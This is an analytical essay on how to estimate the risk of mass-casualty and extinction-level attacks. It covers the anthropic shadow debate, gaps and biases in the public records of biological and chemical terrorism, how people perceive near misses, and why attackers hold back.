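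Thomas thinks the 5.5 figure comes from neglecting a base rate. A doctor makes the same mistake by looking only at a test result and ignoring how common the disease is. In the volcano model, people who know their planet has survived for a long time but have not yet studied its geology should already think eruptions are very rare. Finding one eruption in every 11 periods should then raise their estimate, but only to about 1 in 11.

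The case that worried Ćirković and colleagues most, where every eruption is fatal, works the same way. Survivors will find no past eruptions and should conclude that the chance of one is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be a little too low, as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

### Survivorship bias and the Martian

The anthropic shadow seems persuasive largely because it resembles *survivorship bias*, the error of treating the cases that passed through a filter as typical. In Thomas's example, David finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because David looked for people who had reached 100 and could have found some even if the diet were bad for them. But if he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they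 were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

Thomas draws the same lesson from a standard example about fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally, she cannot infer from this whether the pond has smaller fish. But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so the fact that she could not have had different evidence does not by itself settle what she can infer from her evidence.

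These examples do not tell us which version we are in. To decide, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth many generations into a history of occasional eruptions, none of them fatal, and Jill, a Martian of the same generation who studies Earth from Mars, where there are no volcanoes to fear. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack's birth but not Jill's. She could therefore have found a dead planet, so there is no anthropic shadow for her. She finds that Earth's inhabitants have survived a long history, counts the eruptions, and estimates their chance from that count as anyone would.

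If Jack and Jill share everything they know, both know the history of Earth, the deadliness of eruptions, and that Jack and Jill exist and belong to the same generation. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". For that to justify different estimates, being Jack rather than Jill would have to be more likely at some eruption rates than at others. But at every rate he could be either of two people, and the natural view is that each is equally likely. Jack should therefore adopt Jill's estimate.

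This seems to be the best argument in the dispute, because it isolates the supposed cause of the bias, that Jack could not have seen the alternative, and shows that it makes no difference. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, takes another route to the related conclusion that the logic of these arguments applies to anything that may have passed through a selection process, not just to observers.

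A commenter on *Anthropically blind*, an online essay that also rejects special rules for reasoning about our own demise, posed a puzzle in which you toss several coins at once and die if they all come up 1. You do not know which of the coins can come up 1. The commenter held that an anthropic shadow appears as soon as there is more than one coin. With two coins, you might see each come up 1 on a different toss, and you would then know that the next toss could kill you, even though you had survived every toss so far. That is a good reason for alarm, but a spectator in no danger could infer the same risk from the same tosses. The puzzle resembles terrorism more closely than volcanoes do, because a mass-casualty attack requires motive and capability together, and each has appeared without the other.

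### The disputed step

Thomas's argument is weaker at an earlier step, before he compares Jack with Jill, where he assumes that Jill should treat eruptions like coin tosses. Unlike a typical coin toss, a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live. Whether that matters depends on disputed views about *self-locating evidence*, which is evidence about who, where or when you are.

Suppose you know that the world contains either 10 people or 100, and you think each equally likely. You do not know which person you are, and then you learn that you are Jacob. The chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so you should now think the small world ten times as likely as the large one. If fatal eruptions lead to fewer people, the same reasoning favours a high rate of fatal eruptions. This is a version of the *doomsday argument*, the argument that we should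 expect humanity to end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests.

Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in normal situations, and need not first work out what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. Otherwise, he says, our ordinary reasoning about a coin would depend on the coin's later effects on the size of the population. He admits that this is "bound to be one of the points of controversy". His position is reasonable, but it is a choice among rival principles and does not follow from the mathematics of the volcano model.

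Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe the main rival approaches. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from a population of observers, as in the example of Jacob. Critics ask whether that population should be all humans, all intelligent beings, or only those alive now. This is the *reference class* problem, and different answers can lead to very different conclusions. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence supports theories that made it more likely. This tends to favour theories with more observers and can cancel the doomsday argument, but it also strongly favours any theory that fills the universe with life, before any astronomical evidence is considered. Brewer and colleagues propose their own method, which combines the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists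 with the chance of picking that person out of the population. They argue that any sufficiently large reference class then gives the same substantive answer, though they leave the formal theory for later work.

An even more basic disagreement is whether our existence counts as evidence at all. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, describes the same choice between treating the existence of life as evidence and taking it for granted from the start. Someone who takes for granted that there are observers now, after this many periods, cannot also count survival as evidence of a low rate. Thomas's first step then no longer applies, so nothing cancels the second, and the anthropic shadow applies in full.

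It is hard to find a principled reason for taking so much for granted. Rose (2024), in an online post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found Thomas's paper of that name persuasive. In the comments, a reader named Trammell tested the paper's argument by imagining a world that lasts at most two years. The chance of extinction after the first year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both are equally plausible at the start. Someone alive in the second year should put the probability of the higher risk at 36 percent, down from 50. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions agree on this, and the answer would be the same if the event were rain instead of extinction. Staying at 50 percent would require a rule that first picks a year and then picks a world that still has people in it that year, and Trammell doubted that anyone holds such a rule.

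Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the agreement no longer holds if there are two inhabited planets. The self-sampling assumption then gives 38.5 percent, slightly closer to the original 50. Trammell answered that the small difference comes from the doomsday argument, not the shadow. Finnveden was largely persuaded, but thought there might still be a true shadow if the reference class contained only people at the same stage of a young civilisation's history. The 2010 paper does not argue for such a class, and Finnveden called it "pretty wild" to just assume one.

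The most practical objection under Rose's post came from Will Howard, who asked whether survivors would make bad decisions. In Howard's game, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After many safe draws, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Every player who gets that far has seen no red balls, so every one of them will trust the jar, including those whose jar is dangerous. A player whose earlier draws were only for practice would have seen the red balls and known better. Howard later withdrew the objection, after a simulation suggested that trusting the draws is the best policy for survivors too. Dangerous jars kill most of their players before the choice arises, so most of those who face it have safe jars. (Howard did not prove that there are no exceptions.)

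None of these exchanges refutes Thomas, and the people who objected most strongly mostly came to agree. However, *Anthropic shadow*, a reference entry on the same forum, still describes the effect as making people underestimate the risk of extinction.

### How long our species has lasted

Two attempts to measure real risks show how much the correction matters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 87,000, about a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore considered the true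 rate almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

They then checked whether the anthropic shadow might bias the result. Early humans could not study fossils or estimate extinction rates, so perhaps a species can do so only after it has survived for a long time. They tried four models of how humans became capable of science: through a single lucky step, a step that grows more likely with time, a series of steps, or a fixed waiting period.

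With a single lucky step, the correction never raises the limits by as much as a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would have had to do so quickly, and would find that they had a short past. The method is seriously weakened only if the time needed to develop science is fixed or nearly fixed. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a past at least that long, and could learn nothing about the risk from it by this method. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected this model as implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing can hardly have been fixed.

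Thomas argues that the correction was a mistake even for a fixed wait. The adjusted formula gives the probability that humans would last 200,000 years *given that* they lasted long enough to become scientists. It therefore assumes a long stretch of survival that is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived until now and have become scientists. Its probability is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species which survives this long has developed science by now. The second factor does not depend on the extinction rate, so it does not affect comparisons between rates. The original limits stand, whichever of the four models is right.

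The two sides therefore disagree about the method but almost entirely agree on the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with evidence that depends much less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per year. Both are consistent with a low natural extinction risk.

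Tegmark and Bostrom's own attempt to avoid the anthropic shadow has held up less well. They reasoned that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise early in the universe's history, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, catastrophes that strike more often than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas applies the same correction here, because their method takes the evolution of observers for granted. The survival of our part of the universe for 13.7 billion years then gives a more reassuring limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

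The physicist Adrian Kent raises a different objection in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early. The Earth's formation date is therefore evidence about the rate only if the catastrophe could also prevent planets from forming, which an asteroid strike could not. The objection is correct for most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom list, but probably not for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and leave nowhere for planets to form. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version. They use the formation date for vacuum decay and rely on the survival of other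 planets and stars for most of the other dangers.

Neither set of limits applies to weapons. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only certain technologies made possible, and name engineered microorganisms as an example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. As a contrast, they cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. Even if just one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his estimate puts the risk of extinction in 1962 at more than four times their highest limit for natural causes.

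### Attacks that leave people alive

The shadow would barely affect estimates of mass-casualty attacks even if Thomas were entirely wrong. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 0.1 and the chance that an attack leaves observers is 0.99. Survivors should expect to find attacks in 0.099/0.999, or 9.91 percent, of past periods. The true figure is 10 percent, so the correction is under 1 percent.

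| Chance that observers survive (Q) | Frequency survivors should expect if P = 10% | How far the true chance exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.91% | 1.01 times |
| 90% | 9.09% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 5.26% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 1.10% | 9.1 times |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

The choice of P hardly matters here, because the true chance exceeds the expected frequency by a fraction (1 − P)(1 − Q)/Q, which is less than (1 − Q)/Q. When Q is 0.99, the excess is at most about 1 percent.

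A Q of 0.99 is also much too pessimistic for these attacks, because it means that one in 100 would kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rough power-law model, which probably overstates the danger, implies that about one in 22,000 biological attacks with more than 1,000 casualties would end humanity. At that rate, the correction would be less than 0.005 percent. For comparison, choosing Laplace's prior instead of Jeffreys's nearly doubled the estimated risk for the next decade.

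The correction is just as small when the record contains no attacks. After 50 years without one, a full-strength anthropic shadow with Q at 0.99 would raise the rule-of-three limit only from 5.82 to 5.87 percent a year.

The dead cannot estimate risk, so the relevant chance might be that of each observer's own survival. In a world of eight billion people, that chance is more than 99.9999 percent for an attack that kills 1,000. Even an attack that killed half of humanity would leave four billion people who knew that it had happened.

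Extinction is a different kind of event from even a very large massacre. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The dispute about the shadow makes a practical difference only for attacks that could do this. If the shadow is real, the absence of such an attack in the past is almost no evidence about its likelihood, whereas if Thomas is right, it is as informative as the absence of any other event.

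The absence of an extinction attack may still tell us very little about the risk of one. Fifty years without an extinction attack give the same upper limit on annual risk as 50 years without any other kind of attack, 5.8 percent, which is too high to be reassuring about the end of humanity. A much lower estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as how difficult it would be to cause human extinction.

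Smaller attacks provide some of that evidence, since they leave survivors who can record them. Anyone trying to kill everybody would probably fall short at least some of the time and kill thousands or millions instead, and no such failures are on record. This is weaker evidence if the weapon either fails completely or kills everyone, but few weapons behave like that. The record of attacks does have gaps, but they come from secrecy and poor reporting rather than a lack of survivors.

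## What does the public record of attacks and plots leave out?

A government could hardly hide an attack that killed 1,000 people, so the record's count of zero is probably correct. The record of smaller attacks, failed attempts and plots is much less complete. START built its databases entirely from public sources, without interviews or restricted government files. Binder notes that cases often become public late. When START updated the collection, it also searched the years back to 2000 for events it had missed.

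These gaps have little effect on the yearly risk that Laplace's rule gives. If all 284 attacks and attempted attacks in START's database were serious attempts at mass killing, the risk is 2.8 percent a year. If only 30 were serious, the rule gives each one a higher chance of success, and the risk is 2.7 percent a year. But an analyst who miscounted the serious attempts by a factor of ten would badly misjudge how many people are trying and how capable they are.

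### Plots that never became attacks

Of the 593 events in START's main database, 309 never became attacks, because the plotters gave up or somebody stopped them. The number of such cases that become public seems to depend partly on the country.

| Country | Recorded events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share that never became attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 74% |
| United States | 125 | 49 | 61% |
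| Japan | 40 | 27 | 33% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 19% |
| China | 24 | 23 | 4% |

Chinese police have presumably stopped more than one plot in 35 years, so the last row probably reflects the government's decision not to publicise them. American courts are unusually open, and Binder thinks this is the main reason a third of the individual perpetrators START has identified were active in the United States. But Russia has the highest share of plots in the table, so openness cannot be the whole explanation.

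The share of events that were attacks also differs by ideology. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database were attacks, compared with 70 of the 199 Islamist events. Police may have watched Islamist groups much more closely, or the anti-abortion attackers may have needed less preparation, leaving little time to stop them.

The public record omits foiled plots that stay secret and plots that people quietly drop. This makes the risk look too low, because those plots involved people who were willing to try. Binder raises the possibility that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into unconventional weapons, though nobody has demonstrated this. Plans can change more than once. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped.

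Yearly totals of foiled plots are also hard to interpret. According to Binder, they rise and fall with enforcement, and around the time of the Islamic State's campaign they lagged its attacks by one to two years. A year with many foiled plots may have had more plotters, or only more investigators looking for them. Aviation incident reports have the same problem. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a confidential system through which American pilots report dangerous incidents, and warns that changes in the number of voluntary reports are not a reliable sign of changes in safety.

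### Attacks that nobody recognised

In September and October 1984, 751 people in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, got food poisoning after eating or working at local restaurants. The county usually had fewer than five such cases a year, according to *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*, a summary from CHDS, an American homeland-security school. Health officials considered a deliberate attack but thought it unlikely. According to an account from George Washington University, they first blamed poor hygiene in the restaurants, although some residents suspected the Rajneeshees.

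About a year later, the officials learned the truth, and only because the FBI was investigating the group for other crimes. Investigators found a matching strain of bacteria in a laboratory at the commune, and members confessed. The investigation of the outbreak did not appear in a major medical journal until *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997). According to Food Safety News' *Salmonella Bioterrorism*, hardly anyone outside Oregon paid attention to the case for years.

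If the group had committed no other crimes, the outbreak might still be attributed to poor restaurant hygiene. Officials missed the cause of an outbreak with 150 times the usual yearly number of cases, so they could easily miss the cause of a smaller one. Unrecognised attacks therefore make the past look safer than it was. But all the victims in Oregon survived, and an outbreak that killed 1,000 people would attract far more investigators, so the attacks still missing from the record are probably small.

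Aum Shinrikyo's history also had to be revised. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* dates the cult's work on nerve gas and its failed efforts with biological agents to 1990 to 1995. The public learned about most of this only after the Tokyo attack of March 1995, when police arrested the leaders and members began to talk. Nine months earlier, the cult had released nerve gas in Matsumoto, where seven people died within days and an eighth died in 2008. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The cult's biological attempts had caused no known illness, and nobody outside the group had recognised them as attacks.

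An analyst who counted biological plots at the end of 1993 would thus have missed one of the most ambitious on record. Relying on that count, the analyst would have underestimated motive, since a wealthy organisation was repeatedly trying to kill people, and overestimated capability, since every biological attempt missing from the count had failed.

### Hoaxes and talk

Hoaxes and empty threats distort the record in the opposite direction, making attempted attacks look more frequent than they are. They also make attempts look less likely to succeed, because someone who mails harmless powder has no chance of killing anyone.

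In *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, Mauroni (2014), who directed a US Air Force centre on weapons of mass destruction, identifies the FBI's definition of such weapons as another source of inflation. The definition covers any amount of any chemical, biological or radiological material, as well as explosives, so an official can truthfully report a steady stream of "weapons of mass destruction" cases that posed no risk of mass deaths. Mauroni found no terrorist attack with such weapons anywhere in the preceding five years, but only by setting that definition aside.

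A forecast of deaths should leave out hoaxes, because a hoax is not a failed attempt at mass murder. Some researchers count hoaxes as attacks, which makes sense when studying fear and disruption. Nicole Tishler's article on terrorist hoaxes in Perspectives on Terrorism (2018), for example, examines hoaxing as a mode of attack in its own right.

Carus's later review rejected some supposed uses of biological weapons but also found that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, with fairly limited effects, according to a summary, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use* (2015). Removing the false cases and adding the missing ones could leave the total about the same while changing most of the cases in it.

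### Which groups can researchers study?

Case studies are biased toward failures, because researchers learn most from the confessions, seized documents and trials that follow arrests. START's file on individuals cannot include anyone who has not been identified. Binder concludes from START's data that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. This may well be true, but START does not know the education of 393 of the 541 people in the file, and skilled attackers may be harder to identify.

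The 2001 anthrax letters are a good reason to be cautious about lists of identified attackers. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins, an experienced government scientist, as the sender, and he killed himself before any trial. Until he was named, such a list would have omitted perhaps the most expert attacker.

Judging attackers by those who were caught therefore makes the danger look too small. This bias has a limit, because an attack that killed thousands would be publicly known even if nobody could say who did it. Any capable groups that researchers have missed gave up quietly, attacked on a small scale without being identified, or have not acted yet.

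Readers who rely only on case studies of famous groups will also overestimate how far an ordinary group gets. Researchers have studied Aum Shinrikyo extensively because it got so far, while people who lost interest after a week left nothing to study.

### Did prevention keep the record clean?

Some attacks may be missing from the record because police, intelligence services or export controls prevented them. If so, the record reflects the risk with those efforts in place, and the risk without them could be much higher.

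Suppose the authorities stop nine out of ten plots that would otherwise have killed 1,000 people. After 50 years without an attack, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the attack rate at 0.06 a year. That limit covers only plots that get past the authorities, so without prevention it would be ten times as high, at 0.6 a year. If the authorities have never stopped such a plot, the limit is 0.06 a year with or without prevention. Nobody can tell from the absence of attacks alone which case is closer to the truth.

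The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison asked whether the world had avoided nuclear terrorism through luck or by reducing the risk. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, gives much of the credit to the campaign against al-Qaeda, which killed or captured most of its leaders and left the others struggling to survive. Governments also removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted over 50 civilian research reactors. Allison also lists developments that raised the risk, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of US-Russian nuclear security cooperation after 2014.

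Allison asks readers to imagine what al-Qaeda would have done after 2001 if it had kept its headquarters in Afghanistan. More attacks seem very likely, but it is less clear that they would have involved unconventional weapons, since the group had already spent five years there without managing such an attack. Allison also notes that in the 16 years after September 11, no terrorist attack of any kind killed more than 100 people in the United States, where guns and trucks are easy to get. Controls on nuclear material cannot explain that, but counterterrorism in general might, as might a shortage of people who wanted to carry out such attacks.

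Mauroni doubts that government policy deserves the credit. The campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted plans for unconventional weapons, but the groups may never have had much interest in them or the ability to use them. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA column for workplace-safety professionals, illustrates this doubt with an old joke about people who snap their fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants. Security agencies have a reason to claim credit, because their budgets depend on the threat, but they also have reasons to keep real successes secret, such as protecting an informant. Public claims could therefore overstate or understate the number of foiled plots.

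To settle this, it would help to know how far the plotters in foiled cases had got, whether any of them had the necessary skills, and whether they or an undercover agent first suggested the weapon. Little research has addressed these questions. According to *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, scholars had studied attacks and attempts for more than two decades without examining foiled plots. The article found that police searches and surveillance stopped many of these plots, but that it was unknown how others were stopped. Government files may fill some of the gaps, probably decades after the events.

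Places where nobody was in a position to prevent an attack help test whether prevention explains the absence of attacks. When the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, Western intelligence agencies feared that it would make a weapon from radioactive equipment on a college campus there. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* reports that the equipment was untouched when the group lost the city. No police force had protected it. The group may have lacked interest or not known how to use the equipment, but prevention is a poor explanation.

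At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's database took place amid an active insurgency, where ordinary policing is weak, and none of them came close to killing 1,000 people with a chemical or biological agent. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups, which makes the low death tolls more informative. This evidence is limited because many insurgents wanted to win battles and had no particular reason to kill as many civilians as possible. Still, together with Aum Shinrikyo, which worked for years with little police interference, these cases suggest that prevention explains at most part of the absence of mass-casualty attacks.

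### When should a near miss be alarming?

Industries in which accidents are rare learn from near misses. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that the absence of accidents is a noisy measure of safety in such industries, so nuclear engineers measure how close each hazardous event came to an accident by estimating how likely it was to damage the reactor core.

The same method applies to plots. Ten failed plots that each had a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people add up to 0.1 expected attacks, while a single failed plot that had an even chance adds 0.5, which makes it five times as worrying as the other ten together. Nuclear engineers can calculate such probabilities from detailed models of a particular plant, but nobody has a comparable model of a terrorist group, so the chance that a plot would have succeeded is largely a matter of judgement.

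A failed attempt should raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others', depending on what they believed beforehand. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempt should have raised the estimates of people who thought no group would ever try to kill thousands with an unconventional weapon, and lowered those of people who already knew the cult was trying and expected its money and scientists to be enough. The cause of the failure also matters. If the attackers failed because of an obstacle that would stop most others, the next attempt is less likely to succeed than it seemed. An accident that is unlikely to happen again is much less reassuring. Similarly, an arrest is more reassuring if it came from routine surveillance, which will probably catch other plotters, than if it came from a lucky tip.

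People often treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

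How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and stresses that the same event can often be seen either way. A government that presents a foiled plot as a policing success encourages people to see it as resilient, even if the plot failed mainly because of luck. But near misses do not always have much influence on later decisions. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996 in which needless evacuations for the first played only a minor role in people's decisions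 about the second.

However, not every near miss should be treated as a warning. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. But investigators usually find those near misses by looking back from a disaster, and judging how worrying they were would also require counting the near misses that led to nothing. Near misses are hard to count because some events felt dangerous when the real danger was small, and others were dangerous without anyone noticing, as *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post on global risks, observes. Official lists may not help much. The US military counts no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and the journalist Eric Schlosser argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that its list omits important ones.

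In a field study and two laboratory experiments, *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* also found that, as time passed, people came to see a failed attack as having been further from success, which partly explained why they worried less about similar attacks. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it. A change in security or in the attackers' abilities would be a good reason to give an old plot less weight, but time does not change how close the plot came to succeeding.

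## Have few people wanted to kill on this scale?

Most terrorists could probably have killed more people than they did. Guns and bombs can kill dozens in a crowded place, but only 994 of the 13,274 deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's data, or about 7 percent, killed ten or more people. Some of the other attackers must have been incompetent or unlucky. But if many of them did not want a high death toll, the absence of mass-casualty attacks is much less puzzling.

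Brian Jenkins, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the best-known statement of this view. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he told a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that what terrorists wanted was "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". He had been asking whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons. Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the prominent groups of the time, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Red Brigades in Italy, had killed in large numbers. Some bombers telephoned ahead to warn people.

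In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) concluded that a nuclear explosion was among the least likely terrorist threats, because mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. He thought hoaxes and minor nuclear incidents were more plausible, since they could cause political trouble without much danger to the public.

### Reasons to hold back

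Many groups depend on money, recruits and hiding places from people who would be horrified by a massacre. Some also hope foreign governments will recognize them. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, argue that these concerns restrained nationalist groups in particular, because a mass-casualty attack would probably have lost them international sympathy. Such groups also had a homeland, so their enemies could take revenge on the people they claimed to represent.

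With a contagious disease, an attacker could kill those people directly. *Going Viral*, an article about what the COVID-19 pandemic means for bioterrorism, notes that the virus reached almost every country and infected people of every race, religion and political view. It argues that the pandemic has therefore probably put off most groups with limited aims, since they could not keep such a disease away from their own supporters.

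The attackers could also die, though *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* observes that this matters less to people who are willing to die. However, a group that sends members to their deaths usually wants to survive. According to *Terror In Extremis*, a review in The National Interest of a later book by Jenkins, he argues that martyrdom may appeal to individuals, but a group wants to do things that it will regard as successes. This is his answer to the claim that nobody can deter people who expect a reward in the afterlife.

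Some terrorists also have moral limits. They may accept the murder of a politician or a soldier but consider the mass poisoning of strangers "beyond the pale", in Bale and Ackerman's phrase. Such limits are hard to distinguish from calculation, because a group that fears losing its supporters will behave much like a group with scruples. One case suggests that calculation was not the only restraint. Left-wing groups in Cold War Europe wanted to provoke governments into repression, which they thought would radicalise the public. An attack with an unconventional weapon would probably have had that effect, and Bale and Ackerman find it hard to explain why these groups did not see this. Scruples would explain why they held back, but so would a lack of ability. Most terrorist groups before the 1980s seem to have lacked the necessary knowledge, so their restraint was never properly tested.

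Finally, a group that would be satisfied with dozens or hundreds of deaths can cause them more easily, and at less risk to itself, with familiar weapons such as explosives. Jenkins describes exercises in which analysts plan attacks from a terrorist's point of view and find many of the operations that worry governments less attractive or harder to organise. He thinks real groups may likewise consider many methods but keep returning to common ones.

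Bale and Ackerman think the main attraction of unconventional weapons is the fear they cause. People are so afraid of contamination and infection that an attack that killed a couple of dozen might terrify them more than a bombing that killed hundreds. If so, a group could have a strong motive to use such a weapon but no motive to kill thousands with it. This fits the record of hundreds of attacks and few deaths. In Oregon, for instance, the Rajneeshees poisoned restaurant customers because they wanted to keep people from voting in a local election.

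There is a catch in the argument that terrorists want an audience. Bale and Ackerman define terrorism as violence meant to influence people other than its victims, so someone who wants only to kill as many people as possible is not a terrorist at all. By that definition, Jenkins's remark is close to being true automatically, and it says nothing about the people who would be most dangerous. (They include all violent non-state actors in their own study for this reason.)

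### Why have governments used biological weapons so little?

If biological weapons are as cheap and deadly as many people fear, it is strange that almost nobody uses them. It is especially strange that governments don't, since they have far more money and scientists than any terrorist group. Several ran biological weapons programmes during the Second World War and the Cold War. But few programmes are known to have existed since the 1970s, and no government admits to having one today or to having carried out a large-scale biological attack since 1945.

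There are three main possible explanations. The weapons may be much harder to make and use than they appear, because this takes practical and organisational skills that are hard to acquire. Nuclear weapons may have made them unnecessary, since a state with a nuclear arsenal already has a more reliable way to threaten its enemies, and a state without one has to fear nuclear retaliation. Or there may be a taboo against using them. Explicit bans on poison in warfare date from the 1400s, the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and a 1972 treaty also banned their development.

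Only some of this applies to terrorists. A taboo might restrain a group that wants respect, and practical difficulty would affect a small group even more than a government. But a cult or a lone attacker has no cities for an enemy to destroy. Many governments said their biological weapons were only for retaliation, and they rarely had clear plans for using them in war. Their behavior is therefore good evidence that an actor can have such weapons for decades without wanting to use them, but we can infer little from it about people with less to lose.

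*Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (1998) rejected both past non-use and moral repugnance as reasons to dismiss the danger. It argued that some nations and dissident groups already had the motive and access to the necessary skills. The paper is right that repugnance does not restrain everyone, but it goes too far in calling such arguments invalid. A taboo that restrained nine out of ten potential attackers would greatly lower the risk, even though it would not remove it.

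### Who has pursued biological weapons?

Very few terrorist attacks have involved biological weapons. Of more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019, *Going Viral* counts only 38 that did, or fewer than one in 5,000. That could mean that few terrorists wanted to use such weapons, or that many wanted to but could not.

McCann (2024) tried to find out what distinguishes terrorists who pursue biological weapons from other terrorists. Everyone in START's POICN database pursued an unconventional weapon of some kind, so McCann merged it with other databases to allow the comparison. The combined data cover individuals and groups from 1990 to 2016, including many that used only conventional weapons. McCann used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that an actor had pursued a biological weapon varied with each of several characteristics, holding the others constant.

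The most important predictors of whether an actor pursued biological weapons were the actor's ideology and whether the actor was an individual or a group. Actors in countries with more ethnic diversity were less likely to pursue them. Actors in countries that scored higher on measures of government quality were also less likely to do so, though this relationship varied between models.

A companion study of all four kinds of unconventional weapon, *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, had similar results. The strongest predictors of pursuing these weapons were acting as an individual, having an Islamic ideology and living in a country with little ethnic diversity. The University of Maryland's *Unconventional Weapons of Terror* reports that age, employment and ideology are associated with violent extremists' decisions to pursue chemical or biological weapons.

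These results fit Jenkins's account of restraint fairly well. Several of the pressures he describes, such as keeping a group together and keeping its supporters, do not apply to someone who acts alone. Religious groups may also care less about public opinion if they think their main audience is God, although Bale and Ackerman stress that most of them care about it to some degree. But the finding about individuals could also reflect which plots are discovered, since a large majority of the individuals in the data were in the United States, where open courts make plots easier to find. The finding about ethnic diversity may also reflect differences in discovery, since it is hard to see why a more uniform population would make anyone want a biological weapon.

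Regression results of this kind also cannot show how common the motive is. If one in 1,000 violent groups pursues a biological weapon, and groups with a certain ideology are three times as likely to do so, only 3 in 1,000 groups with that ideology pursue one. The share of pursuers in McCann's data does not indicate their share of all terrorists either, because it depends on which other cases the databases contain.

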